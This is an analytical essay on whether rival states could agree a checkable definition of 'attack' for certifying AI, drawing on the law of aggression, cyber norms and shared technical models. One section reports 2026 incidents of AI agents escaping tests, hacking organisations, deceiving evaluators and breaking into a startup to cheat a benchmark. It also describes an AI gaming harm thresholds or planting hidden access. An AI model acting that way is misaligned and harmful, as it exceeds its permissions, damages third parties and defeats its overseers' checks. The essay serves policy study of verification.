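International law has several definitions of "attack". Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force between states, while Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice reserved "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. It held that a state commits an armed attack by sending an armed band across a border if the "scale and effects" of the band's operation would have made it an armed attack, rather than a mere frontier incident, had regular troops carried it out. The Court set no numerical threshold for either scale or effects. The United States has since rejected this distinction between armed attacks and lesser uses of force, arguing that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence.

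A separate body of law governs how armed forces fight once a war has begun. Schmitt's *"Attack" as a Term of Art in International Law* explains that "attack" in this law means a type of military operation subject to particular restrictions. The Tallinn Manual, a non-binding study by a group of legal experts, adapts this meaning to computers by classing a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects.

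This legal test comes closest to a predicate that a proof checker could use. It applies to one operation at a time and depends on the operation's forecast effects, whatever the weapon. A world model provides such forecasts. If both states accepted the model, whatever it predicted would count as foreseeable, so they could stop arguing about what State A should have foreseen. They would still have to set a probability threshold. Israel's official position, for example, refers to consequences with "some likelihood of occurrence" and enough causal proximity to the act, neither of which is a number.

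States also disagree about which damage counts. According to CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, which collects national positions, Denmark, Israel and Peru count only physical damage. France, Germany, Japan and several others also count operations that disable the target without breaking it. If the effects are temporary, France counts them only if the victim has to act to restore the system, such as by reinstalling a network.

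Applied to four kinds of hostile act, the tests give these results:

| Act | Use of force | Armed attack | Attack in war, if only physical damage counts | Attack in war, if loss of function counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage by copying data | No | No | No | No |
| Planting access for later use | No | No | No | No, until someone uses it |
| Deleting data | Depends on scale and effects | Only in the gravest cases | Only if injury or physical damage follows | Yes, if a service stops working |
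| Blockade of ports | Yes, in the case of the mines laid in Nicaragua's ports | Depends on scale and effects | Yes if mines damage ships, no for closure alone | Unclear if the port works but no ship can reach it |

Planted access is the most worrying case in the table for a promise about AI. A state that finds a rival's hidden access in its power grid has good reason to be alarmed, yet no test in the table counts this as an attack. A limit on the probability of a future attack might catch it, since access makes a later attack more likely, but only if the model includes what other people and systems will do with the access. Otherwise State A's certified AI could plant the access, never use it, and pass, even though an officer in State A has the password and could use it later.

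Tests based on effects also count as attacks some acts that states do not regard as attacks. Kliem, in *You can't cyber in here, this is the War Room!*, rejects such tests as inconsistent with how states treat economic sanctions and the damage that espionage causes. Sanctions can do more harm than many cyber operations, but the states that drafted the Charter in 1945 refused to count economic pressure as force.

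The Tallinn Manual lists eight factors likely to influence how states react to borderline uses of force. A model could estimate some of these, such as how severe the effects are and how soon they appear. Others include the operation's military character and whether international law already tolerates acts of that kind. The Manual says the factors are not formal legal criteria, and nobody could turn them into a predicate without inventing weights that no state has accepted.

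### Intent and the AI incidents of 2026

In ordinary speech, an attack is something one side means to do. Several reports in the summer of 2026 showed how badly this definition fits AI agents. Anthropic said its models had left a test and entered the systems of three organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents a week earlier. In August, OpenAI and Britain's AI safety institute revealed further cases (Constantin, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, 2026). The institute's evaluation found that agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions online (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

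Kervin (2026), in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, describes OpenAI's models as breaking into a startup to cheat on a benchmark, when nobody had told them not to. A predicate for "attack" that required a wish to harm the victim would probably miss this intrusion, because the models were pursuing a test score and their developer had not ordered the break-in.

If a state's AI did this to a rival's grid operator, the rival would see only the intrusion. It could not tell an accident from an attack disguised as one, and a state planning an attack would have every reason to disguise it. Checking the AI's intent directly would bring back the problem the agreed model is supposed to avoid. Dalrymple and colleagues make this point about a rule that a chatbot must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying the rule would require reliably extracting the chatbot's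 beliefs, which is difficult when nobody can interpret the system.

The law of war gives some support for leaving intent out of the definition. CCDCOE reports that few have accepted the argument that an attack requires a purpose or motive to cause harm. The law on armed attack is less clear. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice said it was hard to classify some border incursions because it knew little about their circumstances or possible motives.

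Intent could still affect what happens after a breach. State B may reasonably want an apology and a repair for an accident, and something harsher for a deliberate act. Diplomats can judge intent from whatever evidence they have, and the proof checker does not need that judgement.

### Five ways to write the predicate

A list of forbidden acts is the easiest predicate to check. It might forbid State A's AI from ever sending a command to a registered grid controller in State B. Dalrymple and colleagues give a civilian equivalent, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A list misses every method its writers did not think of. It would also forbid some helpful acts, such as disconnecting a registered controller to stop a blackout from spreading, unless the states wrote in an exception.

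A threshold on physical effects, such as deaths or megawatts lost, covers attack methods not yet invented. It misses espionage, planted access and the deletion of bank records, and it could wrongly forbid an AI that administers sanctions from blocking a shipment of medicine. It is also vulnerable to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once somebody optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for harm may match human judgement in normal conditions but fail reliably when a capable AI plans around it. An AI that needed to put pressure on State B could look for ways to cause damage that falls just under the threshold or that the threshold does not measure.

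A ban on unauthorised entry into the other side's systems would have covered the intrusions of 2026, along with planted access. It requires less forecasting, because the check depends on who owns a machine and who has permission to use it, and not on most of what happens afterwards. Lawyers have not agreed on when a remote intrusion violates a state's sovereignty, as CCDCOE's *Scenario 20* explains, but two states could define a boundary for their own purposes without settling that question. The ban misses attacks from outside the boundary, such as flooding a network with traffic, jamming a satellite or switching off the time signal, as well as malicious updates that the victim agreed to install. It also forbids ordinary spying, which international law does not prohibit as such and which few governments would give up.

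A learned classifier is a neural network trained on examples that people have labelled as attacks or not. The specification stays in formal logic but uses the network to determine whether something is an attack. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked, and put this design one step above hand-written rules for limited properties. Rivals might reverse that order, because the proof would show only that the network never labels anything an attack, and whoever trained the network could have taught it to ignore certain attacks. Denmark and France would also label some of the same examples differently. Nobody can read the rule the network has learned, so it is hard to know in advance what it would wrongly forbid.

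The remaining option is to define an attack as whatever a named judge, such as a joint panel, rules to be one. A judge can weigh consent, custom and provocation in ways that no formula can. But the checker needs an answer before the AI acts, so the model would have to predict the ruling, and an unusual but harmless action could fail the check because nobody knows how the panel would rule. An actual ruling may come years too late. Nicaragua brought its case in April 1984 and got its judgment in 1986, after the United States had withdrawn from the proceedings on the merits. Letting the victim decide would be faster, but State B could then call anything an attack. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar power when it ruled that the United States could not decide for itself whether its embargo was "necessary" for its security under the 1956 treaty.

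A combination looks more workable than any one of these. The states could ban unauthorised entry into a short list of systems, such as grid controllers, hospitals and nuclear command networks. Each state might accept giving up AI espionage against those systems in return for the same protection. They could add the list of services with notice periods, and use a threshold on physical effects to catch some of what both lists miss. A joint panel could extend the lists between certificates. Even then, State A's AI could still steal industrial secrets, plant a backdoor in an unlisted factory or delete a newspaper's archive without breaking its promise.

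## Have rival states agreed on what counts as an attack?

Rival states have agreed on a written definition of aggression, and American and Russian experts have agreed on a definition of "cyber attack". But the texts either left the final decision on what counts to a political body or did not bind the states most likely to break them. The main exceptions are agreements that regulate specific acts without trying to determine who the aggressor is.

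### Fifty years of failed drafts

In the 1920s the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, wanted a definition of aggression to help its Council decide who had started a war. Its experts could not write one and instead listed factors for the Council to weigh, according to the history published with Wilmshurst's *Definition of Aggression*, a guide on the UN's legal website. In 1945 several delegations asked for a definition in the UN Charter, but most of the responsible committee refused, partly because modern warfare made it hard to cover every case. The Allies then tried German leaders at Nuremberg for waging aggressive war. The judges called this the supreme international crime, but states still could not agree on how to define it, according to *The Kampala Compromise on the Crime of Aggression* (Kreß and von Holtzendorff, 2010).

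The Soviet Union proposed a definition in 1950, the year the Korean War began. It listed acts and defined the attacker as whichever state committed one of them first. The United States, France and Canada led the opposition to any fixed definition and wanted to leave the decision to the Security Council, according to the history *Defining International Aggression*. The Canadian delegate also pointed out that the Soviet list left out land blockades, which Soviet troops had used against Berlin two years earlier.

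A UN commission of lawyers next tried to define aggression and failed. Its rapporteur concluded that aggression was by its nature impossible to define. In 1952 the General Assembly declared that a definition was both "possible and desirable" and appointed a committee of fifteen states, whose members agreed unanimously not to vote on any of the drafts. A committee of nineteen met in 1956 and could not agree on whether a definition was a good idea. A third committee, appointed only to decide when the Assembly should take up the question again, met in 1959, 1962 and 1965 and postponed the matter each time.

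Cold War hostility explains part of this delay. Wilmshurst also writes that some governments feared any list would be incomplete and therefore misleading, while others thought a definition would make peace harder to achieve by reducing the UN's flexibility. A fourth committee, with 35 members, began work in 1968 and needed seven annual sessions. The General Assembly adopted its text without a vote on 14 December 1974, as an annex to Resolution 3314.

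### What the 1974 definition left to the Security Council

The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974) begins with a general description: a state's use of armed force against the sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of another state. It then lists seven acts:

- invading, occupying or annexing another state's territory
- bombarding that territory or using any weapon against it
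- blockading its ports or coasts
- attacking its armed forces or its fleets
- keeping troops in a host country after its consent has expired, or using them in ways it did not agree to
- letting another state use one's territory to attack a third
- sending armed bands to commit acts as grave as these, or being substantially involved in sending them

A programmer could turn most of this list into a predicate, but the other articles change what the list means. In the notation used earlier for "attack", the whole definition looks roughly like this:

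Aggression(a) = ( Listed(a) ∨ Added(a) ) ∧ ¬Excused(a) ∧ ¬Lawful(a)

Listed(a) is true if act a is one of the seven. Lawful(a) is true if the UN Charter permits the use of force, as it does in self-defence. Added(a) is true if the Security Council decides under Article 4 that an unlisted act is aggression. Excused(a) is true if the Council declines under Article 2 to call a listed act aggression because of "other relevant circumstances", such as the act not being grave enough.

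No verifier could evaluate Added or Excused before an AI acts, because both depend on a later Council vote, which any of the five permanent members can veto. The resolution also offers the definition to the Council only as guidance, so even a plain invasion leads to no official finding of aggression unless the Council chooses to make one.

The delegates disagreed about many things, but Ferencz reports in *A Proposed Definition of Aggression* that they all accepted a format in which the text would reaffirm the Council's authority to add further acts.

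They settled several other disputes by leaving something open. According to Just Security, many states, including the Soviet Union, France and Pakistan, wanted whichever state used armed force first to count as the aggressor. Few openly defended striking first against an expected attack, though others may have resisted a strict rule in order to keep that option. The final text makes the first use of force only "prima facie evidence" of aggression, which counts as proof until someone shows otherwise. This would matter a great deal for an AI that defends a network, because it might disable a hostile server seconds before a predicted attack from that server.

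Landlocked states wanted the ban on blockades to protect their access to the sea, and coastal states worried that arresting foreign fishing boats might count as attacking a fleet. The delegates addressed both concerns in explanatory notes outside the definition. They agreed on the clause about armed bands only after narrowing it to cover sending such groups but not organising or supporting them. Article 7 protects the right of peoples under colonial, racist or other alien rule to "struggle" for independence and to receive support, but doesn't specify whether the struggle may be armed or whether the support may include weapons.

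McDougall (2026), in lecture slides on the crime of aggression, calls the result a face-saving compromise that "barely describes, let alone defines, an act of aggression". That is a harsh description of the list, which is fairly concrete, but it fits the text as a whole.

The Security Council has rarely, if ever, used the definition, but the International Court of Justice relied on it in the *Nicaragua* case. The Court held that the clause on armed bands reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The definition was written as guidance, but this clause acquired legal force and helped defeat the American claim of self-defence. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution that called for compliance with the judgment.

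### What changed when a court had to apply the list

A criminal court cannot easily use a definition that depends on a later political vote, because defendants need to know beforehand what is forbidden. States faced this problem when they gave the International Criminal Court (ICC) power to try individuals for the crime of aggression. They agreed on amendments to the Court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in Kampala, Uganda, in June 2010.

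The amendment in the ICC Review Conference's *The crime of aggression* (2010) repeats the seven acts almost word for word. It adds that a political or military leader commits the crime only if the act's "character, gravity and scale" make it a "manifest" violation of the UN Charter. Under an attached understanding, none of the three is enough by itself.

Kreß, who was a member of the German delegation, and von Holtzendorff describe this as a compromise between many non-aligned countries, which wanted the 1974 list with no threshold, and many NATO members, which wanted to restrict the crime to more serious cases. "Gravity" and "scale" exclude minor incidents. "Character" mainly excludes uses of force whose legality is in a grey area. The states left these disputed cases out of the crime, so they did not have to agree about them.

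Two rivals could do the same for AI and let any action pass if its illegality is open to dispute. Their predicate would then miss some of the actions that worry them most, probably including planting access in a power grid.

The negotiators also relied on judges to fill gaps. Under the amendment, the seven acts qualify as aggression "in accordance with" the 1974 resolution. Kreß and von Holtzendorff call this phrase "constructively ambiguous" because it leaves open whether the resolution's other articles apply too. The legal scholar Michael Glennon objected that the definition of an act of aggression doesn't require the act to be illegal, so a country that bombs an invader in self-defence might fit it. Kreß and von Holtzendorff reply that the absence of a legal justification is an implicit part of the definition. Unlike a judge, a proof checker could not apply this condition unless somebody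 had written it down.

The hardest question was who would decide whether aggression had occurred. The permanent members of the Security Council insisted until the last minutes that the Court should not act unless the Council had first found aggression, but they failed to secure this condition. The prosecutor must check whether the Council has made a finding. If there is none after six months, the prosecutor may proceed with the judges' permission, unless the Council suspends the case. The Court makes its own finding and is not bound by anyone else's.

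But the states limited whom the Court could try. A member state can opt out, and the Court cannot try nationals of a non-member for aggression unless the Security Council refers the case. The United States, Russia and China are not members, and each can veto a referral.

The record since then fits this bargain. By July 2025, 49 of the Court's 125 members had ratified the amendments and the Court had opened no investigation into aggression, according to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025). After half a century of disputes over the wording of the definition, governments were now arguing about whom it would bind. Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu had proposed to remove the opt-out and the exemption for non-members. Supporters stressed that this would leave the definition unchanged, according to the ICC Assembly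 of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2025). France, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Japan were the most prominent opponents, according to Bardelle's *Harmonization of the ICC's Jurisdiction over the Crime of Aggression Delayed* (2025), and the members put off the question until 2029.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a very clear case of a listed act, but the ICC cannot try Russia's leaders for it. Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, therefore agreed in June 2025 to create a special tribunal. Its statute refers to the 1974 resolution but leaves out the list of acts, as International Law Blog's *The Crime of Aggression* (2025) notes. The judges must also take account of General Assembly resolutions on Ukraine, several of which already condemn Russian aggression.

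*The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its "skeleton phase"* (Anderson, 2026) reports that thirty-six states and the European Union set up the tribunal in May 2026. Ukrinform reported that in early December Ukraine was still pressing its partners to speed up the launch. Russia has no part in the arrangement, so the tribunal is evidence of what one side's supporters will accept, but it is little evidence of what rivals would agree on in advance.

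### Words for cyber attacks

Cyber operations barely fit the 1974 list, which covers armed forces, territory and weapons. American and Russian experts tried to define more suitable terms. In April 2011 the EastWest Institute, a think tank, and Moscow State University published definitions of 20 terms, which Route Fifty described in *US-Russian dictionary defines cyber war, other concepts* (2011). In the EastWest Institute's *Russia-U.S. Bilateral on Cybersecurity*, Karl Rauscher, who led the work with Valery Yaschenko of the university, said that Russians and Americans had never before really agreed on such terms. The project added 20 more terms in 2014.

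"Cyber attack" was among the first terms the experts worked on, according to the EastWest Institute. They defined it essentially as the offensive use of a cyber weapon with the intention of harming a chosen target. Both "weapon" and "intention" would be hard to apply in a specification, because an AI that logs into a grid controller with a stolen password may not have used a weapon, and the models behind the intrusions of 2026 had no evident intention to harm anyone.

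The experts could accept such a definition partly because it did not bind their governments. The catalogue entry for Godwin, Kulpin and colleagues' *Critical Terminology Foundations (updated version)* (2014) describes the work as a "track-two" collaboration, meaning one between people who don't officially represent their states.

Russia had already signed a binding text with a much broader idea of conflict. In 2009 it joined China and four Central Asian states in an agreement on information security under the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group. The agreement's definition of "information war" includes damage to computer systems and critical infrastructure, but also mass psychological influence meant to destabilise a society. An AI that published thousands of articles against State B's government could fall under this definition without interfering with any computer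 there. Western governments have generally resisted treating content as a weapon, because this could justify censorship. The signatories mostly wanted to control political information within their borders, so they were not rivals on this point.

Even friendly institutions define attacks differently. CIPedia's *Cyber Attack*, a collection of official definitions, quotes an EU law on the digital security of financial firms, whose definition covers malicious attempts to steal data, gain unauthorised access, or destroy or disable a system. Another European definition covers attacks that use malicious software against information systems. The stolen password would count as an attack under the first definition but not clearly under the second. These differences matter little while each definition serves its own law or programme, but two states that wanted to check the same AI against one specification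 would have to choose a single definition.

In official talks at the UN, states have avoided the choice. In 2013 a group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. A later group recommended eleven voluntary norms in 2015. Under one of them, states should not damage critical infrastructure through cyber activity that breaks their obligations under international law. This falls short of a promise not to attack, because it covers only what the law already forbids, and states disagree about what that is.

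The next group failed to agree on a report in 2017. Several governments objected to language on self-defence and the law of armed conflict, which Cuba said would legitimise military responses to cyber operations. Governments reached consensus in 2021, again on voluntary norms. In July 2025 the UN's members agreed to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, to continue the talks from 2026. It inherits the voluntary norms, but governments have still not settled how existing law applies to particular operations or agreed on what counts as a cyber attack.

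### Glossaries for nuclear weapons and AI

Technical vocabulary is easier to agree on. In 2015 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) published a joint glossary of more than 200 nuclear terms. China led the work. Unlike the US-Russian cyber glossaries, it was official, but a glossary creates no obligations, so states can agree on what counts as fissile material, for instance, without agreeing to give any up.

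Experts convened by the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have met unofficially since 2019 to discuss AI and security, and have worked on a common list of AI terms. Such a list can prevent misunderstandings. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, can mean either "safety" or "security", so a promise about *anquan* might concern accidents, hostile attacks or both. Two states would need to do this kind of work before writing a specification together, but even with accurate translations, they could disagree about whether to forbid a particular act.

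### When rivals did bind themselves

In 1933 the Soviet Union and several neighbours, including Poland, Romania, Estonia and Latvia, signed a convention in London that defined aggression, and Finland joined soon afterwards. Under the convention, the aggressor was whichever state first committed a listed act, such as invasion or a naval blockade. No political, military or economic reason could excuse the act, and no council made the final decision, so the definition is close to what a proof checker needs. The convention is hard to reconcile with the view that states accept definitions only when they can escape them.

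The convention did not protect its members. In November 1939 the Soviet Union accused Finland of shelling the village of Mainila and invaded four days later. Historians generally believe that the Soviet side staged the shelling. Because the definition depended on who acted first, a false report of a first act gave the invader an excuse. False data could similarly mislead a certified AI, which is a further reason not to let it retaliate.

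The law of war is a more successful example. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, any violent act directed at the enemy is an "attack", even if the side that commits it is defending itself. Some unlawful attacks are war crimes. Russia and China are parties to the protocol, but the United States is not. States could probably accept such a plain definition because it applies equally to the invader and the defender, so a state can call its own actions attacks without admitting that it started the war. States still disagree about borderline cases, such as whether disabling a computer counts as an attack.

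The closest precedent for a promise about AI may be the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of dangerous encounters between their navies. Among other things, it forbids ships to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's passing ships. Sailors can see where a gun is pointing, so the two governments did not have to define aggression or decide whose ship had provoked the other. They signed less than eight months after formal talks began, and the two navies then met every year to discuss complaints.

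Rival states have accepted binding definitions that no political body could override when those definitions described conduct without assigning blame. They have been much less willing to accept a binding test of who is the aggressor. Some did so in 1933, but the strongest of them broke the agreement within seven years.

A treaty can leave a phrase ambiguous for judges to interpret later, but a proof checker's result immediately decides whether the AI may act. The states would therefore have to agree on the meaning in advance, and could keep political discretion only over how to respond to a breach. The checker would need a predicate that is more like the naval rule and need not mention "attack", such as a ban on commands to the other state's registered grid controllers.

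## Have rival states ever relied on a shared technical model?

Governments that distrusted each other have accepted a computer model as a common reference several times, but the clearest examples concern pollution, mining costs and cars. A model of acid rain shaped a 1994 treaty between former Cold War opponents, and a model of mining costs changed positions on both sides of the Law of the Sea talks. A UN regulation on automated cars, which both Russia and Ukraine apply, compares the car's driving with a mathematical model of a careful driver. The models narrowed the technical disagreements, but politicians still decided who should pay, by when and under whose authority.

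### Acid rain and the RAINS model

Sulphur from coal burned in one country can fall as acid on the lakes and forests of another. In 1979 governments from both Cold War blocs signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution to deal with this. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that these governments took their first step towards reducing acid rain in 1985 without an integrated model. Each party to the 1985 protocol had to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by at least 30%. A flat rate is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for where the sulphur lands or how much each cut costs.

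Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, were already working on an alternative. The United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries had founded the institute in 1972 so that scientists from both blocs could work together. Its model, RAINS, connects four things:

- Emissions: how much sulphur each country releases, given the fuel it burns and the filters it installs.
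- Deposition: how much of that sulphur lands in each square of a map of Europe.
- Critical loads: how much deposition the soils and lakes in each square can take without significant harm, as far as scientists know.
- Costs: the cheapest way for each country to reach a given level of emissions.

The link from emissions to deposition is a simple sum:

D(j) = B(j) + Σ over i of T(i, j) × E(i)

Here E(i) is what country i emits, T(i, j) is the fraction of it that lands in square j, and B(j) is the sulphur from sources outside the model. *Acidification in Europe*, by Alcamo, Amann and colleagues, explains that RAINS can start from energy use and calculate the damage and the costs, or start from an environmental target and find the best distribution of cuts.

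Suppose a lake in State B can absorb 5 units of sulphur a year, its critical load, but receives 11. State A emits 100 units, of which 8 reach the lake. State B also emits 100 units, but only 2 reach the lake, and 1 more comes from elsewhere. The two states want to close 60% of the 6-unit gap, so deposition has to fall by 3.6 units. Equal cuts would remove 36 units in each state, or 72 in total. If a unit costs the same to remove in either state, the cheapest plan removes 45 units in State A and none in State B, so State A has to pay for all of it.

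The parties supplied much of the data themselves. Governments reported their emissions and energy plans, and many sent their own maps of critical loads. The values of T came from a joint European programme with modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow, which could compare its predictions with measurements from stations across the continent. Negotiators also had results from models built at Imperial College London and the Stockholm Environment Institute, which supported the main RAINS finding that flat-rate cuts were not necessarily cost-effective.

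The negotiators of the second sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in June 1994, adopted cost-effectiveness as their guiding principle, according to IIASA. They aimed to close 60% of the gap between deposition in 1990 and the critical loads. The RAINS model could find the cheapest way to close 50%, 60% or 70% of the gap, but the choice of 60% was political, as were the deadlines. Britain agreed to cut its sulphur emissions by 80% from their 1980 level but had until 2010 to do so.

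IIASA's *The RAINS Model* describes RAINS as the first computer model at the centre of negotiations for a major environmental agreement. IIASA is praising its own product, but the protocol gives the claim some support because it set a different ceiling for each country. Those ceilings would have been hard to justify without a calculation that all the countries accepted.

RAINS is a weaker precedent for rivals than its Cold War origins suggest. Scientists and officials from both blocs worked with it in the 1980s, but the Soviet Union no longer existed by the time it shaped a binding treaty. Heavy industry was also collapsing across Eastern Europe, which cut emissions there regardless of the treaty.

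### The price of mining the sea floor

In the 1970s several companies hoped to mine manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps of metal ore that lie on the deep ocean floor. Under the planned Law of the Sea treaty, they would have to pay an international authority for the right to mine. Delegates therefore had to set fees for an industry that did not yet exist. Developing countries suspected the companies of understating their future profits, and Western governments depended on those companies for most of their figures.

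J. D. Nyhart and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *A Cost Model of Deep Ocean Mining and Associated Regulatory Issues* in 1978. Their model followed an imaginary project from exploration through mining and shipping to metal processing. It estimated the money flowing in or out each year, F(t), and solved for the project's rate of return, r:

Σ over t of F(t) / (1 + r)^t = 0

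A user could change metal prices, building costs or the fees and see how r changed. The formula gives more weight to early payments, and this weighting turned out to matter a great deal.

*Getting to Yes* (Fisher and Ury, 1981) recounts that India, speaking for developing countries, proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, while the United States wanted none. The MIT model showed that such a fee, due five years before a mine earned anything, would make mining almost impossible. If a company needs a 15% return, $60 million paid five years early costs it as much as $121 million paid when revenue begins. India's delegate agreed to reconsider. The model also showed that companies could afford some initial fee, and the Americans changed their position.

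The model's origins were not neutral, since an American university, MIT, built it with funding from the US Department of Commerce. Delegates could still question the modellers and ask for runs with different assumptions, partly at informal seminars hosted by Quaker and Methodist groups. It probably helped that the results were awkward for both sides. James Sebenius, a member of the American delegation who later wrote *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984), described the computer as a kind of mediator.

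The delegates were able to settle what mining companies would pay without agreeing on how profitable mining would be. Under the 1982 Convention, a company could choose to pay either a charge on the value of its metals or a smaller charge plus a share of its profits. The share ranged from 35% to 70% and rose with the return on investment. Delegates who expected huge profits could therefore expect a large share of them, while those who expected small profits knew that companies would pay less. Rival states that disagree about a forecast could use a similar arrangement, in which an AI's permissions widen or narrow depending on an outcome that both can measure later.

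The model had no bearing on who should control the new authority or whether companies should have to share their technology. The United States voted against the Convention in 1982, largely because of such questions. A 1994 agreement dropped most of the payment terms before anyone had mined under them.

The International Seabed Authority later hired another MIT group to help it design new terms. MIT Materials Systems Laboratory (2022) compared four models of nodule mining, including one from Germany's economics ministry. The researchers had no access to the German model, so they worked from a published report and the ministry's answers to their questions. Even a delegate who accepts every equation in a model can object that it leaves out what matters most, and some of the criticism of MIT's new model concerned omissions. In ISA's *Economic Model of the System of Payments and Stakeholder Feedback*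 (2020), two stakeholders point out that the model counts only the money passing between those directly involved and ignores costs such as damage to ecosystems.

### A mathematical driver as the standard for cars

RAINS and the MIT model helped governments negotiate. UN Regulation No. 157 is closer to an agreed model for AI, because it is used to judge how a machine behaves. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways without input from the driver. The original rules took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), raised the limit to 130 km/h.

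The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To give "preventable" a numerical meaning, the regulation describes a simulated driver who is competent and careful. If this driver would have avoided the crash, the automated system should avoid it too. For a set of traffic conditions ω, the test is roughly:

Fault(ω) = Crash(system, ω) ∧ ¬Crash(careful driver, ω)

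This has the same form as ARIA's sample specification, with a careful driver as the baseline. The do-nothing baseline would make little sense for a car already moving at speed.

The regulation offers two such drivers as guidance. One, which came from Japan, recognises a danger and then brakes hard. The other anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it, and the European Commission's research centre has published its code. Their main parameters are:

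| Parameter | Reactive driver | Anticipating driver |
|---|---|---|
| Sign that another car is cutting in | Its centre is over 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | It is moving closer and on course to enter the gap ahead |
| Time to recognise the risk | 0.4 s | No separate time |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Build-up of braking | 0.6 s to full force | 12.65 m/s³ |
| Hardest braking | 0.774g (7.6 m/s²), or 0.85g once the other car is fully in front | 6 m/s² |
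| Comfortable braking | Not used | 4 m/s² |
| Hardest braking expected from the other car | Not used | 7 m/s² |
| Gap to leave when both cars have stopped | Not used | 2 m |

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when another car moves into its lane at a steady 20 km/h. The gap shrinks by 11.1 metres every second. The reactive driver takes 1.15 seconds to recognise the danger and start braking, during which the gap shrinks by 12.8 metres. It shrinks by another 6.2 metres while the braking builds up and 5.1 metres more before the speeds match, so the driver needs a gap of about 24 metres. The crash was therefore preventable if the gap was 30 metres when the other car first strayed too far from the centre of its lane, but the automated system is excused if the gap was only 20 metres at that point.

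The anticipating driver calculates two risk scores between 0 and 1. A "proactive" score, P, rises when the gap would be too short if the other car suddenly braked. A "critical" score, C, rises when the cars are heading for a collision at their present speeds. The driver then brakes at:

4 × P if C = 0, or 4 + 2 × C if C > 0 (in m/s²)

In the same example, P rises above zero once the gap falls below about 49 metres, so this driver starts braking gently much earlier. A crash could therefore count as preventable under one model and unpreventable under the other.

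The calculation covers only three situations: a car cuts in, a car moves out of the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car in front suddenly brakes. It is also a simulation, so it doesn't prove that the system will behave well in every case. National authorities add track tests, road tests and spot checks of the manufacturer's documents. The manufacturer keeps its most confidential analysis on its own premises but must let the authority inspect it there. Rival states might find this arrangement useful.

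Carmakers and parts suppliers raised "concerns" about a proposed performance model in a July 2021 paper, which appears in GlobalAutoRegs' list of UN documents, *UN Regulation No. 157*. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025) tested both simulated drivers on 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. One generally braked later than the human drivers had, and crashed in three cases where they had avoided a collision. An automated car judged against that simulated driver would have been excused for crashing in the same three cases. Nobody had previously checked the two models against human behaviour in real emergencies, although the regulation had been in force for years.

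The United Nations lists 57 parties that apply the regulation, including the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, China and India are not on the list, although ARAI, an Indian automotive research body, drew on the regulation for a draft national standard. Little can be inferred from the presence of both Russia and Ukraine. A new regulation automatically applies to every party to the underlying 1958 agreement that does not object, so neither country had to make a decision about the other.

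### The 2026 rules drop the numbers

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for fully automated driving, with the support of the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and Canada, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). China co-chaired the drafting group, as Yicai's *China Shapes First Global Rulebook for Self-Driving Cars* reports. At the time, American officials were describing their work on automated vehicles as part of "a race with China to out-innovate". The rivals cooperated on the behaviour of an AI system, but without a shared numerical model.

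A manufacturer must instead present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It must also run an audited safety management system and report on how its vehicles perform on the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the rules set no quantitative performance requirements. A typical provision requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

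The competent and careful driver is still used as a general idea. A proposed text for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers explain how they define this driver and account for national differences. They could use a simulated driver, another method or a combination, and the guidance would not presume any approach is better.

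There are good technical reasons for the change. Three motorway situations and a handful of parameters cannot describe city streets with cyclists, roadworks and children. The rules also have to work both in Europe, where authorities approve a vehicle before it goes on sale, and in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own. But the looser text probably also made agreement easier, because neither the United States nor China had to accept a number the other had proposed.

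Each government also kept control of its domestic rules. China told the forum that its national regulation would build on the draft with "additional and more detailed provisions", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the United States can decline to adopt the global regulation by sending a written notice with its reasons. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not write the text into its law. A parallel version for countries in the 1958 agreement is still pending. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

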